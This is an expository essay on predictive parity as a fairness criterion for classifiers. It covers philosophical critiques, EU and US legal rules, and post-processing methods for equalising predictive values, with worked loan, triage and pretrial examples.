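Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. Long accepts that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but argues that the unequal rates give him no complaint of unfairness to section 2. The teacher would have graded his paper the same way in section 1, so he has no reason to wish he were in that section.

The numbers in the example are evidence against this conclusion. The teacher's As are right for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 (90 per cent) but only 6 of 10 in section 2 (60 per cent). Overall, the teacher makes 4 mistakes in section 1 and 8 in section 2, so Filbert may well have a reason to prefer section 1. Looking only at the grade that was equally reliable in both sections hid this difference, just as looking only at equal PPVs can hide a gap in NPV.

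Long's point still holds if the example is changed to satisfy overall predictive parity. Suppose each section has 90 papers, with As and Bs deserved in the same proportions as before, and in both sections 80 per cent of the papers given each grade deserve it. The share of A-worthy papers that receive a B is then 7 per cent in section 1 and 47 per cent in section 2, although the teacher is equally accurate in both.

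Whether Filbert should envy section 1 depends on why the rates differ. Moving him would not change his grade if the A-worthy papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline, but it might if the teacher marked that section more harshly. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* also offers a formal defence of the idea that unequal error rates give people a reason for envy. It sets out conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to "envy freeness", and others under which predictive parity is equivalent to "prejudice freeness".

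Long gives another example that is harder to answer, in which a hypothetical programme gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. In Broward County, equalising the false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some of them would not get money that white defendants at the same risk received. Equal error rates can therefore work against a disadvantaged group when the label brings a benefit.

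Predictive parity is open to a similar objection. A single cut-off usually gives groups different PPVs, and equalising the PPVs by setting a different cut-off for each group means treating people at the same risk differently. Long's arguments support calibrated scores and justified cut-offs, which do not guarantee equal PPVs.

### Calibration or equal predictive values

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses an example about coins to distinguish calibration from predictive parity. Each person receives a coin at random and goes at random to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

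| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| NPV | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so Hedden calls it perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal PPV and equal NPV, even though the base rates are the same. Only calibration within groups remains as a possible requirement of fairness. The predictive values differ because the coins in room B have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which is the infra-marginality problem again.

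Hedden qualifies this conclusion by saying that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, because an algorithm might also have to ignore group membership or stand-ins for it. Violating the other criteria can still be evidence that something is wrong. Hedden also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it, so a fair algorithm can contribute to an unjust decision.

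In the example, a gambler who sees the number on each coin can ignore the PPV gap, but one who sees only the prediction "heads" should bet less on room B. Similarly, the argument about evidential weight supports calibration if a judge sees the score, and overall predictive parity if the judge sees only "high risk" or "low risk".

*People are not coins*, a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, accepts that the criteria Hedden rejects are not necessary for every automated decision system, but argues that they are relevant, and may be necessary, for some of the most widely used ones. Hedden's example does not rule this out, because a single counterexample refutes only the claim that the criteria are necessary for every system. Hedden also acknowledges that rooms differ from races. A room does not shape the coins people receive, and real groups with equal base rates probably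 have more similar spreads of risk than the rooms do.

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) criticises calibration, the criterion that Hedden did not reject. Supporters of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of the outcome in each racial group and each age group, but to 92.5 per cent among men and 67.5 per cent among women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her chance is 80 per cent if we consider her race or her age, 67.5 per cent if we consider her sex, and 70 per cent if we consider all three.

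Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on which group we compare them with, and calibration by race does not show that race is the right group. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. The objection applies equally to PPV. A high COMPAS score was right much more often for men than for women, so similar PPVs by race did not mean that a woman's high score was as reliable as a man's.

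Hu's argument defeats the promise to individuals, but not the more modest claim that equal predictive values by race prevent one error, systematically misjudging the average risk in a racial group. Avoiding that error still matters to a court with a history of making it, but the audit has to justify its choice of groups.

Some philosophers have responded to these disputes with new criteria. Nielsen and Stewart's *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024) proposes Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its properties. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

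### Why equal predictive values may not amount to fair treatment

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about people, while fairness usually concerns how we treat them. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, whereas the two possible mistakes in a civil case are about equally bad.

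A formula in Long's paper shows how belief and consequences combine. Let c be the harm of acting when one should not, and m the harm of failing to act when one should. A decision maker who wants to minimise expected harm should act if the probability is above

c / (c + m)

If wrongly convicting someone is ten times as bad as wrongly acquitting them, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11, or 91 per cent, probability of guilt. If the harms are equal, it is 50 per cent. The PPV does not measure how harmful either error is, so equal PPVs cannot show that a decision maker weighs the interests of two groups properly.

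Belief and treatment are harder to separate than Hellman's distinction suggests, because the decision also depends on the probability. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60 per cent for Black defendants, and a judge who thinks an 8 means the same for both groups detains everyone with that score. This false belief leads to unequal treatment because, as Long points out, the judge is in effect applying a lower threshold to Black defendants.

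The formula also shows that a policy can fail predictive parity because it weighs harms correctly. Long mentions reasons to think that pretrial detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. If so, c is larger for them, and a higher cut-off may be justified. People above a higher cut-off are more likely to reoffend, so the PPV for Black defendants would rise and could then differ from that of other groups.

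To illustrate the burden on wrongly flagged people, Hellman uses the example of a disease test given to 100 members of each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results that are right | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Negative results that are right | 14 of 20 (70%) | 57 of 79 (72%) |
| Healthy people who test positive | 20 of 34 (59%) | 5 of 62 (8%) |
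| Sick people who test negative | 6 of 66 (9%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |

The test nearly satisfies overall predictive parity, but if a positive result meant detention, most of the innocent Greens would be detained and almost none of the innocent Blues. Hellman suggests comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. For COMPAS it was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. She treats a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that an earlier injustice is being compounded, not as unfairness in itself. Her caution is wise, because the ratio also differs between Hedden's two rooms, at 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

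Predictive parity also does not measure how many deserving people a classifier rejects. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women would repay a loan. A lender approves 500 men, of whom 400 repay, and 10 women, of whom 8 repay. The PPV is 80 per cent for both sexes, but the lender approved 80 per cent of the men who would repay and 1.6 per cent of the women who would repay.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) argue in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that a group fairness test depends on a choice about which people have an equal claim to a benefit. Equal TPR, for instance, compares people who would repay, while predictive parity compares people who received the same label. The latter comparison makes little sense to an applicant who complains that her label was wrong.

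The PPV is often closer to the concerns of the organisation using the classifier. A lender, for example, loses money when approved borrowers default. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the interests of decision makers, such as profit, and define bias as a departure from those interests. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare.

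Lastly, a PPV gap may be due entirely to different base rates. A screening test with the same error rates in two populations has a lower PPV where the disease is rarer, and changing the test would not remove that difference in prevalence. Engelmann, Bernabeu and Storkey argue more generally in *Parity in predictive performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness* that requiring equal performance assumes the groups are equally difficult to predict, which is unlikely in practice.

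A doctor still needs to know that a positive result is less reliable in one of the populations. The gap is a reason to interpret results differently or order a second test, even though it is not evidence that the test is biased.

Predictive values can also be equal across groups but low. A "high risk" label that is wrong for 70 per cent of the people flagged in every group still satisfies predictive parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones, and a PPV ratio can detect only the comparative kind.

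### When the problem lies in the outcome

Mayson thinks the choice between criteria doesn't address the deeper problem, which is that any prediction uses the past to guess the future. A forecast made in a racially unequal society will therefore carry that inequality forward, whether a judge or an algorithm makes it. Recorded crime may differ between racial groups because of unequal policing or because of a real difference in offending, and equalising predictive values removes neither cause.

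Mayson argues that a risk we cannot measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion. When we can measure a risk reliably, Mayson argues, the justice system should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible, and risk scores could then help find the people who need it. This also changes the debate about error rates, because a wrongly flagged person who is offered housing or treatment has much less to complain about than one who is jailed.

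Outcome measures can also be biased in medicine. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so they generally cost less than equally sick white patients. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients selected, and would have made up 46.5 per cent without the bias. An auditor who compared PPVs using cost as the true outcome could have missed the bias, because the error was in the definition of a correct prediction.

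Sometimes a better outcome measure is available. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses an algorithm that reads X-rays of arthritic knees. The standard grading scale dates from research on white British patients around 1960 and accounts for little of the extra pain that Black patients report. Researchers trained the algorithm on patients' own pain reports instead of on those grades, and its scores accounted for much more of it.

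### Four questions to ask about a case

These arguments suggest four questions:

1. Who bears each kind of error?
2. Does the label help or harm the person who receives it?
3. Does the recorded outcome measure what the decision is really about?
4. Does a person interpret the label, or does software act on it directly?

The last question matters because the case for predictive parity depends largely on someone reading the label. But equal predictive values don't guarantee that people will use the labels in the same way for each group. Grote and Keeling describe an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants saw algorithmic risk assessments and then made their own, tending to raise the risk for Black defendants and lower it for white ones. Grote and Keeling conclude that patients have a fairness complaint only if the final decision is unfair, so an audit should also cover what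 people do with the labels.

| | Loan: "approve" | Triage: "routine" | Pretrial: "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the errors? | Lender and borrower if a loan fails; applicant if a good one is refused | Patient whose emergency is missed; other patients if staff upgrade too many cases | Defendant detained needlessly; public if a released defendant reoffends |
| Does the label help or harm? | Usually helps | Harms if it delays urgent care | Usually harms |
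| Is the outcome reliable? | Fairly, but known only for approved applicants | Fairly, if the hospital follows up every patient | Doubtful, because it depends on arrests |
| Who acts on the label? | Often software | Nurse or doctor | Judge |

For the loan, predictive parity is a poor choice as the main criterion. If software makes the decision, nobody has to interpret the label, and the worst injustice is probably refusing people who would have repaid. The share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan is more relevant, though the lender can only estimate it. The lender should also check that applicants just above the cut-off repay equally often in each group. The PPV is still useful for checking whether the lender is making loans that one group cannot afford.

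Triage is the strongest of the three cases for overall predictive parity. A nurse reads each label and needs "routine" to be equally safe for every group, so the hospital should compare how often that label is right and, when it is wrong, how serious the patients' conditions are. Grazioso and colleagues consider both sufficiency and separation relevant to most clinical applications. Checking only one can miss a difference between groups. Suppose a model labels 1,000 patients in each group "routine", and 10 in each turn out to be emergencies. The label is equally safe in both groups. But if one group had 100 emergencies in total and the other had 20, the model missed 10 per cent of the first group's emergencies and 50 per cent of the second's.

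A judge needs to know what "high risk" implies, so a large gap in predictive values is a serious defect in the pretrial label. Equal predictive values are still not enough, because the label can lead to the detention of people who would not have reoffended. The court should therefore also examine the false positive rates and consider whether its cut-off reflects the harm of detention. All of these figures depend on arrest records. If the court cannot tell how far policing has distorted those records, Mayson's argument applies, and the label should not be used to justify detention. Long, who defends calibration, also thinks that abolishing most pretrial detention is plausibly the fairest course.

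### What EU and US law require

Neither the EU nor the US rules discussed here make predictive parity the legal test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures, but, as Grazioso and colleagues note, it names no fairness metric. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, emergency triage and certain forecasts of reoffending. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date from August 2026.

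The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, in enough detail to contest the decision. A table of predictive values would not meet that requirement.

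EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend the practice if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The law covers disadvantages a practice *would* cause, so an auditor can look for them before anyone uses the system. Selection rates and error rates show such a disadvantage more directly than the PPV does. Predictive values may help more with the defence, by showing how well the classifier serves its aim.

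US rules on hiring tools concentrate on selection rates. Stanford's course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* list New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool for employment decisions. Under the city's rules, the audit compares how often each group is selected or scores above the median, but does not measure whether the people selected later succeed. An employer could therefore pass with very unequal PPVs, and the federal four-fifths rule has the same limitation.

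Colorado adopted the first comprehensive state AI statute, SB 24-205, in May 2024, but legislators later postponed it, so anyone it might cover should check the current text. Stanford's notes describe the federal executive branch's position as in flux.

American law also affects what an organisation may do about a gap it finds. Constitutional law generally disfavours racial classifications, so many developers assume that they may never use race inside an algorithm. Hellman argues that this assumption is too broad. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and an algorithm given each defendant's race could use housing instability only for white defendants. Hellman contends that such uses may well be lawful, and that the gain in accuracy would reduce the unfairness that ProPublica identified.

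## Changing a classifier so that it meets predictive parity

An organisation that wants to close a PPV gap can change the training data, the training procedure or the labels that a finished model produces. Most methods for closing the gap change the labels, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Researchers call this approach post-processing. It needs only the scores, each person's group and the recorded outcomes, so an institution can use it on a model bought from a vendor. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) applies post-processing to student early warning systems, though to meet other fairness criteria.

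### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a lender has a calibrated score and assesses 500 applicants from each of two groups.

| Score | Group A: applicants / would repay | Group B: applicants / would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 / 180 | 50 / 45 |
| 0.7 | 100 / 70 | 150 / 105 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 0.2 | 100 / 20 | 200 / 40 |

The lender first approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5. It then raises the threshold for group B to 0.7.

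| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 300 / 400 = 75% | 200 / 300 = 67% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| TPR | 300 / 320 = 94% | 200 / 240 = 83% | 150 / 240 = 63% |
| NPV | 80 / 100 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% | 210 / 300 = 70% |

The higher threshold raises group B's PPV because it rejects the lowest-scoring applicants who were previously approved. Half of those 100 people would have repaid, so the group's TPR falls, and the gap in TPR between the groups grows from 10 to 31 percentage points. The NPVs were equal before the change and now differ by 10 percentage points. An applicant with a score of 0.5 now gets a loan in group A but not in group B.

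Overall accuracy stays at 74 per cent whether the lender approves or refuses people with a score of 0.5, because half of their labels are wrong either way.

Changing a group's threshold can move its PPV only within limits. No ordinary threshold can push the PPV below the group's base rate, which is 64 per cent in group A and 48 per cent in group B. Parity is therefore hard to achieve when group B's PPV cannot easily reach 64 per cent.

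### When separate thresholds are the most accurate solution

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, worked out when a designer can rely on group thresholds. They give each false positive a cost of c and each false negative a cost of 1 − c. Without a fairness requirement, the cheapest rule gives the positive label to everyone whose probability of being positive is above c. Their condition is

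lowest PPV of any group at threshold c ≥ highest base rate of any group

If this condition holds, every classifier that satisfies predictive parity at the lowest possible cost uses one threshold per group, perhaps with a random choice for people exactly at the threshold. The loan example narrowly meets the condition for c = 0.5, since the lowest PPV is 67 per cent and the highest base rate is 64 per cent. The condition always holds if no base rate exceeds c, so it tends to hold for decisions in which false positives are especially harmful or few people belong to the positive class.

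The condition fails when one group's base rate is higher than the PPV that another group reaches at threshold c. The designer can then raise the second group's threshold, which rejects many of its qualified members, or lower the first group's PPV by rejecting some of its best-qualified members. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the second group is a large enough majority, no classifier with a threshold for each group achieves the lowest loss.

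Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of being positive, using group membership as well as the other inputs.
2. Check the condition on held-out data. If it fails, the algorithm warns that parity may reduce accuracy. (Another version of the paper recommends considering a different fairness measure instead.)
3. Try a threshold for the first group, and find the threshold for each other group that gives the closest PPV. Because PPV rises with the threshold, a simple search finds it quickly.
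4. Repeat this for many thresholds in the first group and keep the combination with the lowest cost.

They tested it on simulated data and on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. For CelebA, the groups were men and women, and the model predicted features such as a fringe ("bangs"). With two groups, their measure of disparity equals the difference in PPV.

| Test | PPV gap before | PPV gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
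|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, base rates both 20% | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| Simulation, base rates 20% and 60% | 0.113 | 0.038 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Photographs, "attractive" | 0.169 | 0.075 | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| Photographs, "bangs" | 0.069 | 0.007 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Photographs, "big lips" | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.717 | 0.706 |

The first row has no true disparity, so its gap of nearly 5 points comes from chance. The algorithm cannot remove chance variation, and the 0.038 in the second row is about the best result the test could show. Of the 27 features used, only "young" failed the condition.

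On the Adult and COMPAS data, the algorithm also reduced the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues report p-values of 0.0004 and 0.00000003 for these reductions, but the p-values probably overstate the evidence. All 100 repetitions drew on the same people, and the training, validation and test samples add up to 150 per cent of the data, so some people probably appeared in more than one sample.

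### When it pays to refuse the strongest applicants

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked what a lender would do if it wanted as much profit as possible and had to satisfy predictive parity. Their answer follows from four steps:

1. Fix the PPV that both groups must have. Every approved loan then brings the same profit on average, so if that profit is positive, the lender wants to approve as many people as possible.
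2. If the target is above a group's base rate, the lender starts with the strongest applicants and works down until the average probability of repayment falls to the target. This is an ordinary threshold.
3. If the target is below the base rate, the average is too high even when the lender approves everyone. It has to refuse somebody, and refusing the strongest applicants lowers the average fastest. The lender therefore approves everyone *below* a threshold.
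4. The lender repeats this for every possible target and chooses the most profitable one.

In the loan example, a lender with a target of 60 per cent would approve all 300 members of group A with scores of 0.7 or less and refuse 67 of the 200 with a score of 0.9.

Baumann and colleagues simulated a lender that gains 7 units from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default. Without a fairness requirement, it approves anyone with at least a 30 per cent chance of repaying.

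| | Group with a 39% base rate | Group with a 60% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Approve above 0.30; PPV 51% | Approve above 0.30; PPV 63% |
| Parity, groups of equal size | Approve above 0.44; PPV 60% | Approve above 0.08; PPV 60% |
| Parity, second group a tenth of the size | Approve above 0.37; PPV 56% | Approve below 0.84; PPV 56% |

In the last row, the lender refuses the 12 per cent of the smaller group who are most likely to repay, whose average chance of repaying is about 90 per cent. Yet it lends to members of the same group who are almost certain to default. Baumann and colleagues call this an extreme form of within-group unfairness.

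Zeng and colleagues' condition fails in both parity rows, because 51 per cent is less than 60 per cent. Group thresholds are still the best solution when the groups are the same size. When the second group is small, the lender loses less by rejecting that group's best applicants than by refusing many more people in the large group.

A regulator could forbid rules that favour weaker applicants over stronger ones in the same group. In this simulation, that would reduce the lender's profit by only about 3 per cent. The lender would then approve everyone in the smaller group and use a threshold of about 0.44 in the larger one, which is hardly fair to the larger group.

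Using ProPublica's data, Baumann and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending and supposed that a court detains people whose predicted risk is above a threshold. When they treated a missed reoffender as ten times as bad as a needless detention, the best single threshold was 0.15, which gave a PPV of 42 per cent for white defendants and 50 per cent for non-white defendants. Under predictive parity, the best thresholds were 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for non-white defendants, so the court would detain almost all of the latter. Detaining more low-risk non-white defendants closed part of the gap by lowering that group's PPV.

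### Equal predictive values for both labels

Overall predictive parity also requires equal NPVs. Once a group's base rate and PPV are fixed, its NPV depends only on how many people receive the positive label. The lender therefore can no longer approve as many people as possible in each group.

In the loan example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 gave both groups a PPV of 75 per cent but NPVs of 80 and 70 per cent. To equalise the NPVs without changing the PPV, the lender could refuse 22 of the 400 approved applicants in group A, chosen by lot. The remaining 378 would still have a repayment rate of 75 per cent, and 70 per cent of the 122 applicants now refused would have defaulted. But about 11 of the 22 applicants refused by lot would have a score of 0.9, while most of the group's applicants with a score of 0.5 would keep their loans.

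Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule for full sufficiency has this kind of unfairness in every group but one, unless equal PPVs happen to produce equal NPVs. Drawing lots is only one way to implement the rule in the affected groups, but no simple threshold will work there.

### Why a constraint on precision is hard to optimise

Demographic parity and equalised odds compare rates whose denominators depend only on the data, but the denominator of PPV is the number of positive predictions, which also depends on the classifier.

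This removes a property on which many optimisation methods rely. If two rules both satisfy demographic parity, tossing a coin to choose between them for each person also satisfies it on average. Predictive parity lacks this property:

| | Group A: correct / labelled positive | Group B: correct / labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 80 / 100 = 80% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Rule 2 | 60 / 100 = 60% | 180 / 300 = 60% |
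| Coin toss, on average | 70 / 100 = 70% | 130 / 200 = 65% |

Both rules satisfy predictive parity, but their mixture does not. Zeng and colleagues add that penalising a PPV gap during training may leave the model stuck at a poor solution, so they adjust thresholds after training.

The difficulty disappears if the designer fixes a target q for the common PPV. The requirement then becomes

correct positive labels − q × all positive labels = 0

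in each group, and any mixture of rules that meet it also meets it. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use this device for two-class problems. They try many targets, solve a linear optimisation problem for each, and keep the best result. The solution specifies a TPR and an FPR for each group, which their method reaches partly by replacing some predictions with random ones.

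They tested it on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a dataset of American census records, which they divided into five groups. Each gap in the table is the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points. An earlier post-processing method produced the rows for a single criterion.

| Data and criteria enforced | Accuracy | PPV gap | NPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: none | 68% | 7 | 3 |
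| COMPAS: demographic parity | 67% | 15 | 9 |
| COMPAS: equalised odds | 67% | 14 | 8 |
| COMPAS: both, plus equal PPV | 61% | 7 | 15 |
| ACSIncome: none | 79% | 23 | 8 |
| ACSIncome: demographic parity | 78% | 35 | 15 |
| ACSIncome: equalised odds | 78% | 33 | 14 |
| ACSIncome: both, plus equal PPV | 69% | 7 | 23 |
| ACSIncome: equal TPR, PPV and NPV | 57% | 11 | 11 |

Enforcing demographic parity or equalised odds widened the PPV gap on both datasets, so an organisation that debiases a model using either criterion should measure PPV again. Also requiring equal PPV reduced the gap on ACSIncome but lowered accuracy by about 10 points. On COMPAS, it only returned the gap to its original size.

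The last row comes closest to overall predictive parity. Jiang and Dobriban loosened its tolerance from 5 to 10 points because they often found no solution at 5. Accuracy fell by 21 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 9 to 57 points. A comparison method that had access to the test outcomes did no better, so the lower accuracy and wider gap come from the combination of requirements, not from a weakness in their algorithm.

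### Parity by making predictions worse

A classifier can reach a PPV ratio of 1 without improving anyone's predictions. In the loan example, the lender could leave group B's threshold at 0.5 and also approve 71 of the 100 group A applicants who scored 0.2. About 57 of them would default. Group A's PPV would fall from 75 to 67 per cent, the same as group B's, and the ratio would rise from 0.89 to 1 without any benefit to group B.

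Some published methods work similarly, such as the score-withholding algorithm of Pleiss and colleagues, which is included in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on bias-reduction methods, describes this algorithm as "sacrificing performance for one group".

An auditor can detect the problem by asking for each group's figures before and after the change:

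- If the higher PPV fell and the lower one stayed where it was, the organisation closed the gap by levelling down. In the example, group A's accuracy also falls from 76 to 67 per cent.
- Within each group, the share of people who receive the positive label should not fall as the score rises. A fall reveals an upper threshold like the one in the simulation by Baumann and colleagues.
- If the same application sometimes gets a different answer when the auditor submits it again, the system is randomising.

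These checks cannot reveal a biased outcome measure. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2023), in *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, warn that post-processing is unreliable when the recorded outcome contains errors, because it uses that outcome to set the thresholds. If arrests are used to measure reoffending, for instance, unequal policing can make the groups' measured PPVs equal when their true PPVs differ.

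### More than two classes

FairBayes-DPP and the method of Jiang and Dobriban handle several groups but only two classes. Methods for more than two classes mostly enforce criteria other than predictive parity. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers demographic parity, equal TPR and equalised odds, and *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) covers demographic parity and equalised odds.

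Putzel and Lee's 2022 method also cannot equalise precision, though it can equalise prediction rates or error rates. It takes a finished model's labels and calculates, for each group, how often to change each label to each of the others.

It also needs a lot of data, because with five classes and two groups it has to estimate 50 probabilities. Putzel and Lee tried this on 1,490 people in an obesity study. On the data used for the adjustment, the average disparity in error rates fell from 0.05 to zero, but on new data it rose to 0.07 and accuracy dropped from 78 to 41 per cent. Disparity on new data rose in three of their four datasets. In the largest, which covered 22,406 law graduates, it fell from 0.11 to 0.01.

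Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, intervene during training instead. Their algorithm trains a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the fairness constraints that the previous ones violated most, and then combines them. It can enforce demographic parity, equalised odds or both. Each constraint must be an average over a set of people that does not depend on the model, such as the members of group A who truly belong to class 2. This requirement excludes precision, which is an average over the people whom the model assigns to a class.

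Boubekraoui and colleagues report precision, averaged over the classes, but they calculate it for everyone together as a measure of quality. Their fairness improvements of up to 92 per cent are in prediction rates and error rates, so they are not evidence about predictive parity.

Fixing a target for each class would in principle extend Putzel and Lee's method to precision, because the constraints would become linear again. But without a more efficient way to search for good targets, trying 20 values per class would mean solving 8,000 optimisation problems for three classes and about 10 trillion for ten.

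### Using group membership at decision time

Group thresholds create a legal problem, because an applicant may be refused a loan that someone with the same score in another group would get. EU law treats less favourable treatment on a protected ground as direct discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues explain that direct discrimination is allowed only under exceptions that the law expressly provides, whereas an organisation can try to justify indirect discrimination. A lender that replaced a single threshold with separate ones might therefore create a disparity that it could not justify, even if it could have justified the original one.

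The lender also needs to know each applicant's group. The EU's data protection regulation gives stricter protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The algorithm of Boubekraoui and colleagues uses group membership in training, but the finished classifier can make decisions without it. The PPV methods of Zeng, Baumann, Jiang and their colleagues all need group membership for each decision.

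Raising the threshold for everyone sometimes closes the gap in PPV. When Baumann and colleagues treated needless detention as ten times as bad as a missed reoffender, the best single threshold was 0.85, and the PPV was 92 per cent for both white and non-white defendants. In the loan example, a common threshold of 0.9 gives both groups a PPV of 90 per cent. But the lender would approve 250 people instead of 700, and its TPR would be 56 per cent in group A and 19 per cent in group B.
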